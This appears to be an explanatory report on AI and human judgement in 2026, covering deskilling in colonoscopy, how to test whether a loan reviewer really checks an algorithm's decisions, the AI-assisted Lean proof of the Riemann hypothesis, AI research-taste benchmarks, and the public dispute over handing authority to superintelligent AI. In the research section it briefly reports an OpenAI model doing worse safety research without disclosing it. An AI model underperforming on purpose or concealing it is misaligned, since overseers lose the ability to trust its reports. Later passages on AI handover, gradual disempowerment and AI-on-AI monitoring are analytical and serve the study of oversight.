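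A larger Japanese study, by Taishi Okumura and colleagues, covered 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies over three years. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who were already good at finding adenomas continued to improve at examinations without AI, and the others showed no significant change. But doctors also gain experience in that time, which could hide a loss of skill.

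A letter about the Japanese study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points to a more worrying result. Doctors working without AI found invasive cancer more than twice as often as those working with it, and also found more large adenomas. The letter suggests that AI may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. The patients were matched rather than randomly assigned, so this is not proof, but it shows why a single detection rate can mislead, since a doctor who finds one tiny adenoma and misses a tumour still counts as having succeeded.

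The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is therefore weak so far, but there is better evidence that people look less carefully when they have help. Budzyń and colleagues cite one experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on, and another in which doctors got worse at detecting breast cancer when they expected its support. This matters more for human review than a lasting loss of skill does, because a reviewer always works with the machine. On the extended mind view, a person who does badly without a tool may be no worse off than Otto without his notebook, but a reviewer has to be able to tell when the tool is wrong.

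### Two hundred files a day

Suppose a bank's program approves or refuses loans, and a loan officer called Anna reviews its decisions before they take effect. She spends one minute on each of 200 files a day and overturns two decisions, or 1 per cent.

It is tempting to conclude that Anna is only signing. But a reviewer of an excellent program would also overturn very little. The same 1 per cent fits all of these cases:

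| Program's wrong decisions | Wrong decisions Anna corrects | Right decisions Anna overturns | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| 20 | 0 | 2 | 22 |

In the top row Anna is a perfect reviewer. In the middle row she misses nine mistakes in ten, and in the bottom row the bank would do better without her. A higher overturn rate wouldn't show that she reviews well either, since she could overturn 30 files a day at random.

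The minute per file is more informative, but only if we also know what the files contain. A minute is long enough to check that the name on a payslip matches the name on the application, but not to read a year of bank statements. The bank's computer would also have a record of how long Anna spends on each file. Spending twenty seconds on simple files and six minutes on difficult ones would show that she at least notices the difference, which she probably doesn't if every file takes almost exactly a minute.

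The bank could test her more directly by planting mistakes, as Dratsch and his colleagues did. Over a month, it could add 40 old files to her queue, each with a known error, such as a debt that belongs to another person. Catching 36 of the errors would show that she is reviewing the files, while catching only three would show that she is mostly just signing them. The bank should also include some correct files, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 40 errors.

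It could also hide the program's decision on some files until Anna has made her own. Suppose she disagrees with the program on 30 of 200 files when she can't see its answer, but overturns only two when she can. The program's answer is then changing her mind in about 28 cases. This would show that she isn't judging independently, but she may still be right to give way, because the program may be right about most of the 28.

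To find out, the bank can follow the people whom the program refused and Anna approved, and see how many repay. If they repay about as often as applicants whom the program only just approved, she is seeing something that it missed. At two files a day, this would take years. The bank also never learns whether the people Anna refuses would have repaid, just as bail records don't show what jailed defendants would have done if released.

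Anna's working conditions matter too. She can add little if she sees only the score and the facts behind it and isn't allowed to phone the applicant. She is also unlikely to overrule the program often if her manager asks for a written justification only when she disagrees with it.

Planted files only work when there is a known right answer, and there isn't one for whether the bank should lend to a single parent with a 15 per cent chance of falling behind on the payments. In cases like that, the bank could ask Anna to write down her reasons before she sees the program's decision, and then check whether she ever acts on them when they conflict with it.

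## Mathematical proofs and experiments directed by AI in 2026

Mathematicians can use a proof checker to verify a formal proof without knowing how it was found, whereas a bank may never learn whether one of its refusals was right. They can therefore let a machine search for proofs in ways nobody understands and still trust the proofs that pass the check. In 2026 they did this on a large scale. The best-known result came on 20 November, when the number theorist Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, a language model made by his employer, the AI company Anthropic.

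The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann put forward in 1859, limits how irregular the prime numbers can be. A standard formula estimates that there are about 78,628 primes below a million. There are actually 78,498, so the formula is off by 130. The Riemann hypothesis implies that for any number x above 2,657, the error is less than

(√x × ln x) / 8π

For a million, this comes to about 550. Riemann himself worked with the zeta function, whose inputs are complex numbers (numbers with a real and an imaginary part). The function's zeros are the inputs for which it equals zero. Riemann thought that every zero, apart from some that mathematicians already understood, has a real part of exactly ½, so they all lie on one line.

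### Alpöge's part and Claude's

Alpöge published a four-page note with the proof, which is the main source on who did what. In a passage that Borretti reproduces in *Re* (2026), Alpöge wrote that as a student he had secretly planned to work on this problem decades later, and had tried to learn every tool he might need for it. His timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November.

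Alpöge's argument is based on a method that Stepanov used to prove a counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. The method relies on counting roots. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 roots, and a root where it vanishes ten times over counts as ten. So if a mathematician can construct a polynomial of degree 100 that vanishes ten times over at every solution of an equation, the equation has at most ten solutions. But Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that vanishing several times over has no obvious meaning for the whole numbers, so the method does not apply to them directly.

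*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Alpöge's account of how they got round this. Alpöge had the two of them combine two quite different ideas in a simplified "toy" setting, then guided the work to the real situation that resembled it. From there, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me". He gave one of what he said were tens of examples. The proof uses a chain of theta lifts, which transfer highly symmetrical functions from one group of symmetries to another, and each lift does the job of one extra degree of vanishing. For a weighted count of the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, which is 1,000 lifts for primes up to a million.

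Maier reports that Alpöge credits Claude with the idea of using such a chain, but Alpöge's passage is less definite. Alpöge wrote that ideas from the toy setting "led us to examine" chains, and credited Claude by name only with the length. On either reading, Claude chose methods as well as carrying them out.

The AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that the proof required extensive guidance from an exceptionally talented mathematician, and that as far as he can tell, current AI could not have found it alone. Alpöge's note supports the first claim. Nobody has tested the second, at least not by giving the same model six weeks to work alone.

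Marcus also called the proof inelegant because it ran to 250,000 pages, a figure from Alpöge's note. A day later Alpöge admitted the figure was a joke, according to Le Fil IA's *« C’était une blague »* (2026).

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Alpöge released the proof as code for Lean, a proof checker like Coq, instead of publishing an ordinary paper. The code fills 175,187 files, with about 17 million lines and some 819,000 theorems and lemmas. Volunteers who unpacked the files found no comments explaining the code.

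The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct the next day. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a definition of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, so the communities did not have to rely on Alpöge for one. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's final theorem was exactly this statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

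A shortened version of 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original, appeared on 25 November. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein, who had checked the long version on university computers, checked this one too. Alpöge had predicted that others would simplify the argument massively, probably at once. He also said that his own code compiled but was full of rubbish.

A shorter formal proof is still hard to learn from. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a draft guide for human readers that had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It reduces the proof's main inequality to thirteen statements in classical terms but proves none of them outright. Rubinstein wrote it with the help of Claude and two other AI systems. Maier said at about the same time that nobody, including Alpöge, could yet explain the proof from end to end.

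This goes well beyond the four colour proof. Appel and Haken could explain why their argument worked, but Alpöge wrote that he had not mastered large parts of his.

### Six hundred and fifty failed ideas

In August, Claude had worked on the same problem with much less guidance. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to it. Anthropic reports that Claude first generated and tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. When Sumner told it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which were copies of itself. They wrote hundreds of short programs, ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros and reviewed one another's arguments. Sumner mostly sent messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself".

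Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6 per cent of the zeros lie on Riemann's line. Claude raised this to 67.2 per cent by combining recent work by several number theorists with a paper from 2000, but it did not prove the hypothesis itself. Subagents then searched for counterexamples, downloaded 54 papers to check that the result was new, and proved it again from scratch. Alpöge and another Anthropic mathematician studied the proof, and two outside experts examined the paper.

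Raising the figure to 100 per cent would not have proved the hypothesis, because there could still be infinitely many zeros off the line. Perfect squares are rare in the same way. They make up 10 of the first 100 whole numbers but only 1,000 of the first million, and their share keeps shrinking towards zero. In that sense 100 per cent of whole numbers are non-squares, even though there are infinitely many squares.

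James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, thought Claude had contributed a real new idea. But he said in Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that even on a very optimistic view, he could not see such methods ever settling the full hypothesis. Anthropic did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof either. Maynard may well have been right about the August methods, since Alpöge and Claude took a different route in November. But anyone who concluded from his remark that AI was still far from the hypothesis turned out to be wrong within about three months.

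Many people did not expect a famous problem to be solved so soon. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Expert forecasters gave a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems, a list of famous problems with million-dollar prizes, by the end of the year. Mowshowitz reproduces a forecast in which Claude gave a proof a 0.05 per cent chance within a 40-day window, without allowing for the possibility that somebody already had one.

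The August and November results seem to support Marcus, since Claude got much further with a number theorist than with someone who offered encouragement. But the comparison is loose because OpenAI's October result, where Alpöge's timeline begins, did not exist in August. Strong results also don't always need an expert guide. On 6 October OpenAI released more than 700 manuscripts on nearly 400 families of problems. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta Magazine report that most of these results came from a single prompt.

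### Was the machine doing what it was told?

In September, before the Riemann proof, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved another Millennium problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the model proved that their solutions can break down after a finite time. The mathematician John D. Cook (2026) compares this with the four colour proof in *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof*. He points out that the mainframe of 1976 only executed the program it was given, and grants that OpenAI's computers did higher-level tasks that were programmed less directly. Still, he doesn't regard the two cases as entirely different, because "machines do what they are told to do".

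The objection that AI only does what it is told repeats Lovelace's remark about the Analytical Engine, and whether it holds depends on what "told" means. A person can specify every step, or can give only a goal and leave the choice of method to the machine. Appel and Haken specified the steps their program followed to test configurations. Sumner gave Claude a goal, and Claude reached a different result that was still worthwhile.

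The table compares several cases.

| Work | Who chose the problem | Who chose the approach |
|---|---|---|
| Four colour proof, 1976 | Appel and Haken | Appel and Haken |
| Knot theory, 2021 | Mathematicians | Machine learning found a pattern, and mathematicians turned it into a theorem |
| Zeros on the line, August 2026 | Sumner set the hypothesis; Claude moved to a related question | Claude |
| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | Alpöge | Alpöge at first, then largely Claude |

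The Navier–Stokes result is harder to classify. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took on the proof after learning that he and Alpöge were using a particular method on a related problem. OpenAI denied all the allegations. If Buckmaster was right, people may have supplied some of the strategy, though not by programming the model.

Cook is right that nothing in these cases contradicts Turing's account of computation. But his comparison with the mainframe fails on the question of who chose the method, and he nearly admits this in his concession about higher-level tasks.

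*Artificial Intelligence and the Autonomization of Mathematics* (Ripoll, 2026) also defends continuity, but from the history of mathematics. It argues that mathematicians had already spent centuries making their work less dependent on experience, so AI is not a rupture forced on the subject from outside. Negative numbers and curved geometries once seemed like fictions, but mathematicians came to accept them because they were coherent. One of Ripoll's examples is a sequence of boxes, each inside the last, that shrink towards nothing. Mathematicians assume that exactly one point lies in all of them. Nobody could shrink physical boxes this way forever, but the assumption lets mathematicians reason indefinitely without checking anything against nature, and machines that manipulate symbols do well at this kind of reasoning.

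This is a good explanation of why AI succeeded in mathematics before it succeeded in, say, running a hospital, but a weaker argument that nothing important has changed. Ripoll concludes that AI may threaten the image of mathematicians as the privileged interpreters of mathematics. He sees continuity in mathematics itself, but leaves room for a large change in who does the work.

Ripoll also thinks AI may be limited to exploring existing formal worlds, and unable to create the concepts that open up new ones, as Riemann did. We can't yet tell from the Riemann proof whether AI can create such concepts. Tao said in March that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas that had seemed unconnected. Alpöge describes two ideas meeting in a toy setting, which sounds more like a connection, but mathematicians will be better able to judge once they have read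 the proof.

In *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Moradifam (2026) argues the opposite, that AI systems "no longer merely execute procedures" because they now formulate conjectures and find proofs and counterexamples. A language model executes a procedure every time it produces a word, so the claim is wrong about the process. But it fits the August result well, and the November result in part, if it is about who chooses the mathematical procedure.

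Moradifam also distinguishes the opacity of the four colour calculation, which has too many steps to check, from that of a neural network, whose steps nobody can interpret. The Riemann proof involves both kinds, but only the first affects whether the theorem is true. Nobody can say why Claude suggested √X, but this doesn't affect Lean's verification of the proof.

As late as July, Moradifam wrote that language models struggle to hold a long argument together. An argument with 819,000 lemmas is exceptionally long, and Lean probably helped hold it together by keeping an exact record of what follows from what. Moradifam notes that language models mostly do not keep such a record by themselves.

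### What mathematicians want to keep

Moradifam expects people to keep the judgements about which questions matter and which ideas are deep. No rule settles these, so they are judgements in the full sense. The August result is slight evidence against him, because Claude dropped the question it could not answer and found one it could. But number theorists had been working on that second question for decades, so Claude did not have to decide that it was interesting.

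The sharpest disagreement about the Riemann proof is over whether a mathematician should release a proof he does not fully understand. The mathematician Brian Conrad told the New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to do so. The pseudonymous number theorist Persiflage (2026) asks in the blog post *Initial Thoughts on RH* whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof in the trash instead. In Persiflage's view, Conrad is thinking of a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it, which is no longer the case.

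Conrad's complaint would be fair if Alpöge had asked others to take the theorem on his word, but nobody had to, because the released code could be checked. Moradifam observes that mathematicians already use the classification of finite simple groups without expecting any one person to hold the whole proof in mind. But people wrote the parts of that proof and presumably understood their own, whereas nobody understood large parts of the Riemann proof on the day Alpöge released it.

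Persiflage compares the discovery to taking a book off a shelf. The image comes from the mathematician Daniel Litt, who borrowed the idea of a library that contains every possible book. Persiflage later agreed with a reader that the comparison made Alpöge sound too passive, and admitted not knowing how to judge his achievement. The comparison also understates how hard the search is. Turing's machine that tries every proof in turn would have to open far too many books to be useful. Finding the right one in six weeks took what people have always called mathematical judgement, whether Alpöge's or Claude's.

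Hadari and Koberda (2026), in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, offer a more careful account of what was missing. They distinguish four parts of mathematical work:

1. Knowledge is the stock of results with the arguments that support them.
2. Understanding is a grasp of how the ideas behind a result depend on one another.
3. Making sense means fitting whole bodies of results into the wider subject, and changing the subject where they don't fit. Geometers did this after the discovery of hyperbolic geometry.
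4. Figuring out means finding the concepts that make a confused situation open to inquiry. Their example is a seventeen-page letter by Robert Langlands that started a research programme still running today.

They build on the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who described a mathematical practice as a combination of five things:

P = (L, S, R, Q, M)

Kitcher describes mathematics as a combination of five parts: its language (L), the accepted statements (S), the accepted ways of reasoning (R), the questions people think important (Q), and their standards and aims (M). In his view, mathematics progresses when the whole combination changes, and adding to S is only part of that. On 21 November, the Lean community's certificate added a famous statement to S, and thousands of published results that had assumed the hypothesis no longer rested on an unproved assumption. Nobody could yet say how the proof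 would affect L or Q.

People can sometimes understand an AI's proof soon after it appears. In October, before the full proof, AI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, the weaker statement that the zeros stay at least a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had unpacked that proof, and that one mathematician called its implications "staggering". So people can still learn from a proof that AI found, and Thurston thought this understanding was what they wanted.

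Hadari and Koberda think that machines may come to produce understanding too, and that mathematics could go on without human participation. They argue that people should still be involved so that each generation passes on a living intellectual tradition to the next, even if progress no longer depends on it. Like Weizenbaum's argument about therapy, this one would hold however much the machines improved. It is also easier to accept than his, because people can go on studying mathematics without depriving anyone of a treatment or a theorem.

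AI may also change what mathematicians find worth studying. Akshay Venkatesh raised this possibility in *Some Thoughts on Automation and Mathematical Research* (2024), before any of these proofs, and Michael Harris did so the same year in *Automation Compels Mathematicians to Reflect on Our Values*. Tao said in March that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to require new mathematics. If a machine can solve a hard problem by combining known results on an enormous scale, difficulty becomes a less reliable sign that a problem is worth the effort.

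A mathematical paper is also weaker evidence than it used to be that somebody understood its contents. In late September 2026 a journal asked either Hadari or Koberda for a quick opinion on a paper by a prominent author, and he began to suspect that AI had generated all of it. He had no particular reason to think the paper was wrong, but he could no longer assume that anybody had understood it. Reviewers now have to judge whether somebody can answer questions about the work, as well as whether the theorems are true.

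### Measuring research judgement

The Riemann proof is only one case, and Alpöge's judgement is hard to separate from Claude's. Experiments in AI research allow a cleaner comparison. Researchers constantly have to decide which experiment to run next, and each one uses expensive computing time.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this kind of decision on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Participants designed experiments and drew conclusions from the results, while a fixed coding agent (a language model that writes and runs programs) ran the experiments. The study also recruited 24 human experts. Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert attempt on each task. If the best expert needed 230 hours of processor time to reach a certain result, the model would need about 100.

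Without the fixed coding agent, a model that programs faster or makes fewer mistakes would look like a better scientist. Because the agent does the programming, the score depends mainly on which experiments the participant asks for and what they conclude.

Comparing the model with the best expert attempt is a demanding test, since a typical expert would have done worse. But only 24 people were spread over the eight tasks, and the best of a few attempts is easier to beat than the best of many. Jaffe and Sherburn also found a trend that is harder to dismiss, with models' efficiency doubling about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, efficiency rises tenfold in ten months, which would put the best model of that December at roughly a quarter of the best expert's efficiency.

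Here a machine does better at what people would ordinarily call research taste. But Jaffe and Sherburn chose the eight tasks and defined success on them. In economists' terms, the model was mostly predicting which experiment would be informative, after people had decided what information was worth having. AlphaZero's positional judgement also turned out to be prediction in this sense.

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates how often OpenAI's agents complete research tasks without help in everyday work. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. The rate varied widely by type of work. It was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

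These rates partly reflect researchers' judgement about what to delegate, because they cover only the tasks researchers chose to hand over. Suppose a team delegates 20 monitoring tasks and 80 serving-code tasks. At OpenAI's rates, the agents complete about 36 of the 100. If the team then shifts to 60 monitoring tasks and 40 serving-code tasks because agents succeed more often at monitoring, the same agents complete about 57. Researchers may also respond to better agents by giving them harder work, which would lower the completion rate. The doubling since March could therefore overstate or understate the agents' improvement.

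When the success rate is 46 per cent, a person has to find out which results to throw away, roughly half of them, much like Anna with her loan files. A failed task doesn't always mean that the agent was incapable of it, since OpenAI found that one of its models did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Researchers evidently still find the help worth having, as the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

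Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, warn against drawing general conclusions from tasks whose results are easy to verify. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on these tasks and on open-ended ones. This is partly because clear results can be used to train AI, as the results of games were for AlphaZero. Tests also favour tasks that are easy to verify, because answers are much easier to score when there is an agreed way to check them.

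Formal mathematics is the extreme case of a field where AI's results can be checked. In July an AI model found a counterexample to a conjecture that had been open since 1939. *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that mathematicians had verified it by the next morning. No comparable check exists for a hospital's new staffing plan. Williams raises the possibility that models can solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

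The argument is sound as a warning, but verifiability does not fully explain which tasks AI does well. OpenAI's agents did badly on code that serves models, even though engineers can test whether such code works. They did well at watching a training run for signs of trouble, where success seems less clear-cut. Even in mathematics, formal checking comes only at the end. Alpöge and Claude could not use Lean to judge whether theta lifts were promising when they were deciding whether to try them.

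Mathematicians also cannot use Lean to decide which of OpenAI's 700 manuscripts are worth a week's study. They have begun to choose for themselves, organising seminars on some and leaving the rest unread.

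## The 2026 dispute over giving AI authority to decide

Mathematicians who choose which of an AI's manuscripts to study are still deciding what matters to them. In the autumn of 2026, people in the AI industry argued in public about whether humans should keep making such decisions once superintelligence exists, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Some expect a "handover", in which humans give AI control over humanity's future. Others would hand over only particular decisions, and much of the dispute came from confusing these two ideas.

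### How the dispute unfolded

In October Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser, gave a lecture at Harvard about what he called the industry's "silent consensus" that machines will replace people as the driving force of society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports him as saying that people in the industry agree this is inevitable, but not that it is good. Ball said he despised the idea. OpenAI published an adapted text, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), on 18 November, with a note that the views were his own.

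A week earlier the writer Ruxandra Teslo had described the same mood in San Francisco. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) opens with an unnamed employee of a large AI company, who told her that rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he could see no other once superintelligence arrives and thought it much better than everyone dying. Teslo also quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction if people built one and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned (that its aims were good ones). He suggests the prompt "please arrange the world as you see fit".

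It is hard to say how many people agree with him. Teslo estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports handover, but she had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks when she wrote her essay.

Executives at Anthropic's rivals then argued for human control. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in November that curing cancer in exchange for losing all control over the future is "a terrible sales pitch". On 22 November, two days after the Riemann proof, Meta's AI chief Alexandr Wang wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI".

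Neither statement named Anthropic, but on 25 November the news site Axios did. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The sources for this claim were unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. The report's other evidence is public, mostly past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A company spokesperson replied that Amodei has often argued for human control and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

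Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Axios stood by its report.

### Doing a task and governing

In his reply, Amodei called letting AI govern society "a terrible idea", according to Constantin (2026) in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. But he has "mixed" views on letting AI complete whole tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. Some of these uses could save lives, but he would accept limits where automation destroys jobs too quickly or where AI builds the next generation of AI with too little supervision. *阿莫迪否认主张把自由意志交给AI* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that his post also said people may want to go on doing some things themselves,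 even where AI does them better, to keep their grasp of what is important.

Critics think Dario Amodei's record contradicts his denial that he wants humans to surrender free will to AI. In February 2026 he told the New York Times that people will really want to hand decisions to AI where lives or safety are at stake. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that his reply did not address such remarks. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, disagrees and finds the denial consistent with everything he knows Amodei has said publicly. The worst he could find was an old company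 slide imagining a "utopia ruled by god in a box", and he doubts that it had full corporate approval.

Most of the remarks Mills collected fit Amodei's distinction. The February remark can be read as being about tasks, and in the same set of interviews Amodei said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they decide worse. His 2024 statement that AI systems would lead research groups and order humans around was a forecast. The hardest passage to fit is in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which sketches a possible economy where AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. It is hard to fit because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. But he offered this economy as one possibility among others, and said the AI's criteria could derive from human values.

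The distinction itself is less clear in the middle than at the ends.

| What the AI does | Who sets the aim | How people could take it back |
|---|---|---|
| Drives a car | The passenger, within traffic law | A regulator withdraws permission |
| Designs a cancer drug | The company that wants the drug | A regulator refuses to approve it |
| Builds the next AI system unsupervised | The company, at least to begin with | The company stops, if it notices in time that it should |
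| Distributes income | The AI, from what it infers about human values | Legislators change the law, if they still control the money |
| Arranges the world as it sees fit | The AI | Only if the AI lets them |

Building AI looks like a task because it is a kind of software engineering, but it is also the task most likely to affect who governs later. Anthropic stated in the filing for its stock market launch that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's code in September, and that each version speeds up work on the next. The figure does not show who decided what the code should do. Amodei wrote that he does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously, but he did not say where the limit should be.

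He also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control while their own products automate just as much. The accusation has some merit. Mowshowitz observes that anyone who lets an AI agent write a program has already delegated some decisions to it, so Altman and Wang cannot mean that AI should make no decisions.

### The argument from lives saved

Mills describes the reasoning of those who favour handing over decisions. Set out in steps, it runs:

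1. AI will be demonstrably better than any person at some decisions on which lives depend.
2. If people keep making those decisions, some will die whom the AI would have saved.
3. Keeping a decision in human hands is not worth those deaths.
4. People should therefore hand those decisions to AI.

The second step assumes that a person who can overrule the AI will make its decisions worse. This is often plausible. Most of the bail judges who overruled a program did worse than the program, and correspondence chess players can now add almost nothing to their engines' play.

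Amodei himself rejects the third step in some cases, because he thinks people should sometimes stay in charge and accept worse decisions. Parents do something similar when they let an adult son choose a career they are fairly sure will make him unhappy. Accepting worse decisions is much harder to defend when they lead to the death of a third party who had no say in who decided.

The argument also doesn't justify a full handover, because it supports delegation but gives no reason to make it permanent. A city that licenses driverless cars for a year at a time saves as many people that year as a city that has given up the power to withdraw the licence. Someone who favours full handover needs a further premise, that people would use this power badly, for instance by banning a safe car after one widely reported crash. Such a ban would do real harm. But treating every such power as one more decision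 that AI could make better would justify handing over government as well as driving. It also assumes that the AI will still deserve the trust in thirty years, when nobody can act on the discovery that it doesn't.

### Driverless cars

Proponents' favourite example is the driverless car. They say that once statistics show such cars are safer, it is logical for people to drive much less, or not at all.

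Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). That is 18 crashes for every 100 the human drivers would have had over the same distance. The human average includes people who are drunk or half asleep, but even someone with half the average number of crashes would have had 50, nearly three times as many as Waymo.

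The figures are weaker evidence about deaths. American drivers are involved in a little more than one death per 100 million miles, so they would probably be involved in only about three over the distance Waymo studied, too few for a reliable comparison. Waymo also did the analysis itself.

On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says that nobody was hurt and there were no collisions. After the ban, it paused driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year. A week later its cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

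California took back only the part of the delegated decision that had gone wrong, and it did so without waiting for an injury. An average over millions of ordinary miles shows little about a rare situation such as a police roadblock. The roadblock resembles the broken leg in Meehl's example, except that here people noticed the unusual fact and the machine apparently did not respond properly to it. So even in proponents' best example, where nearly everyone agrees that fewer injuries are better, the state also cared whether cars obey the police, which a count of injury crashes does not measure.

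None of this refutes the case for driverless cars. If the freeway rides were as safe as the city ones, more people may die while the ban lasts. But the ban was easy to impose because anyone could see what the cars had done, and almost everyone else on the freeway was still driving. If few Californians could drive, the same order would strand most of them, and an official would think much harder before signing it.

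### Consent and the way back

Amodei compares rule by AI with autocracy. An autocrat might decide faster than a parliament, but Amodei thinks no gain in efficiency or security justifies giving up legitimacy or self-determination. Teslo likewise asks where the consent of most of humanity would come in if authority were handed to AI.

People already delegate many decisions to unelected officials, such as judges and central bankers, and this does not usually make the decisions illegitimate. Elected legislatures grant those officials' powers and can change them. A public vote might give an AI authority in the same way. But if nobody could later withdraw that authority, the vote would also bind anyone who opposed it or later changed their mind, and people not yet born. Much of the legitimacy objection therefore depends on whether people can reverse the handover.

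The journalist Garrison Lovely thinks Amodei starts the democratic process too late. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) argues that a legitimate process would begin by asking whether to build a technology meant to replace human labour, and that nobody voted to build it. He is right that there was no vote, but his claim that no public would choose this technology is a guess. People might answer differently if the question mentioned cures for diseases.

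Lovely also quotes a podcast from February in which Amodei suggested that representative governments might have input into Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how the model should behave. Amodei added, "I wouldn't do this today because the legislative process is so slow." That is an argument from efficiency, and it fits poorly with what he wrote in November, although a company's rules for its product are not the government of a country. By September he was telling CBS that some kind of joint governance by democratic countries might be the right direction, though it would take years.

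People could also lose control without deciding to give it up. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests largely because they could not run without human participation. A government that depends on taxing people's work has a reason to keep those people educated and reasonably content. One that depends on taxing AI profits has less reason to do so, and the companies paying those taxes can use their money to influence laws and public opinion.

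In this account, competition largely explains why people lose their role in decisions. Suppose two insurers use the same AI to settle claims, and one also pays staff to check the results. The other charges 5 per cent less and gradually takes its customers. The careful insurer then lets its checkers go, or closes. This can happen without any customer wanting to remove people from the decision or any manager thinking it a good idea. Kulveit and colleagues argue that changes like this reinforce one another until the loss of human influence is effectively irreversible.

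Ball replies that believers in the silent consensus have been wrong about the pace. He argues that if they had been told five or ten years ago what today's AI can do, they would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is. This is fair evidence against a rapid collapse, but it comes from a period when companies still needed people for most things, and the argument about disempowerment concerns what happens when companies no longer do. The Harvard Crimson reports that Ball concedes something close to this, saying that many basic tenets of liberalism may have to go if companies run by AI begin to outcompete those run by people.

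The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that people will lose their understanding more than he fears that they will lose their positions of authority. In comments Castro quotes, he imagines that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. Voters could then still have the formal power to reverse decisions without knowing which ones to reverse. People can sometimes catch up, as mathematicians did with the quasi-Riemann proof, but the mathematicians had an exact statement that didn't change while they studied it.

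Those who want humans to keep control have few detailed plans for doing so. The computer scientist Boaz Barak proposes using AI to monitor AI, and keeping trustworthy systems far enough ahead of untrustworthy ones to contain them. Mowshowitz thinks well of Barak's post but points out that the plan needs a cap on the speed of progress, which Barak does not know how to set. Mowshowitz believes most AI companies know the public does not want to hand control to AI and have no better plan. He knows of only one less bad alternative, which is not to build superintelligence. Lovely would put that option to a vote.

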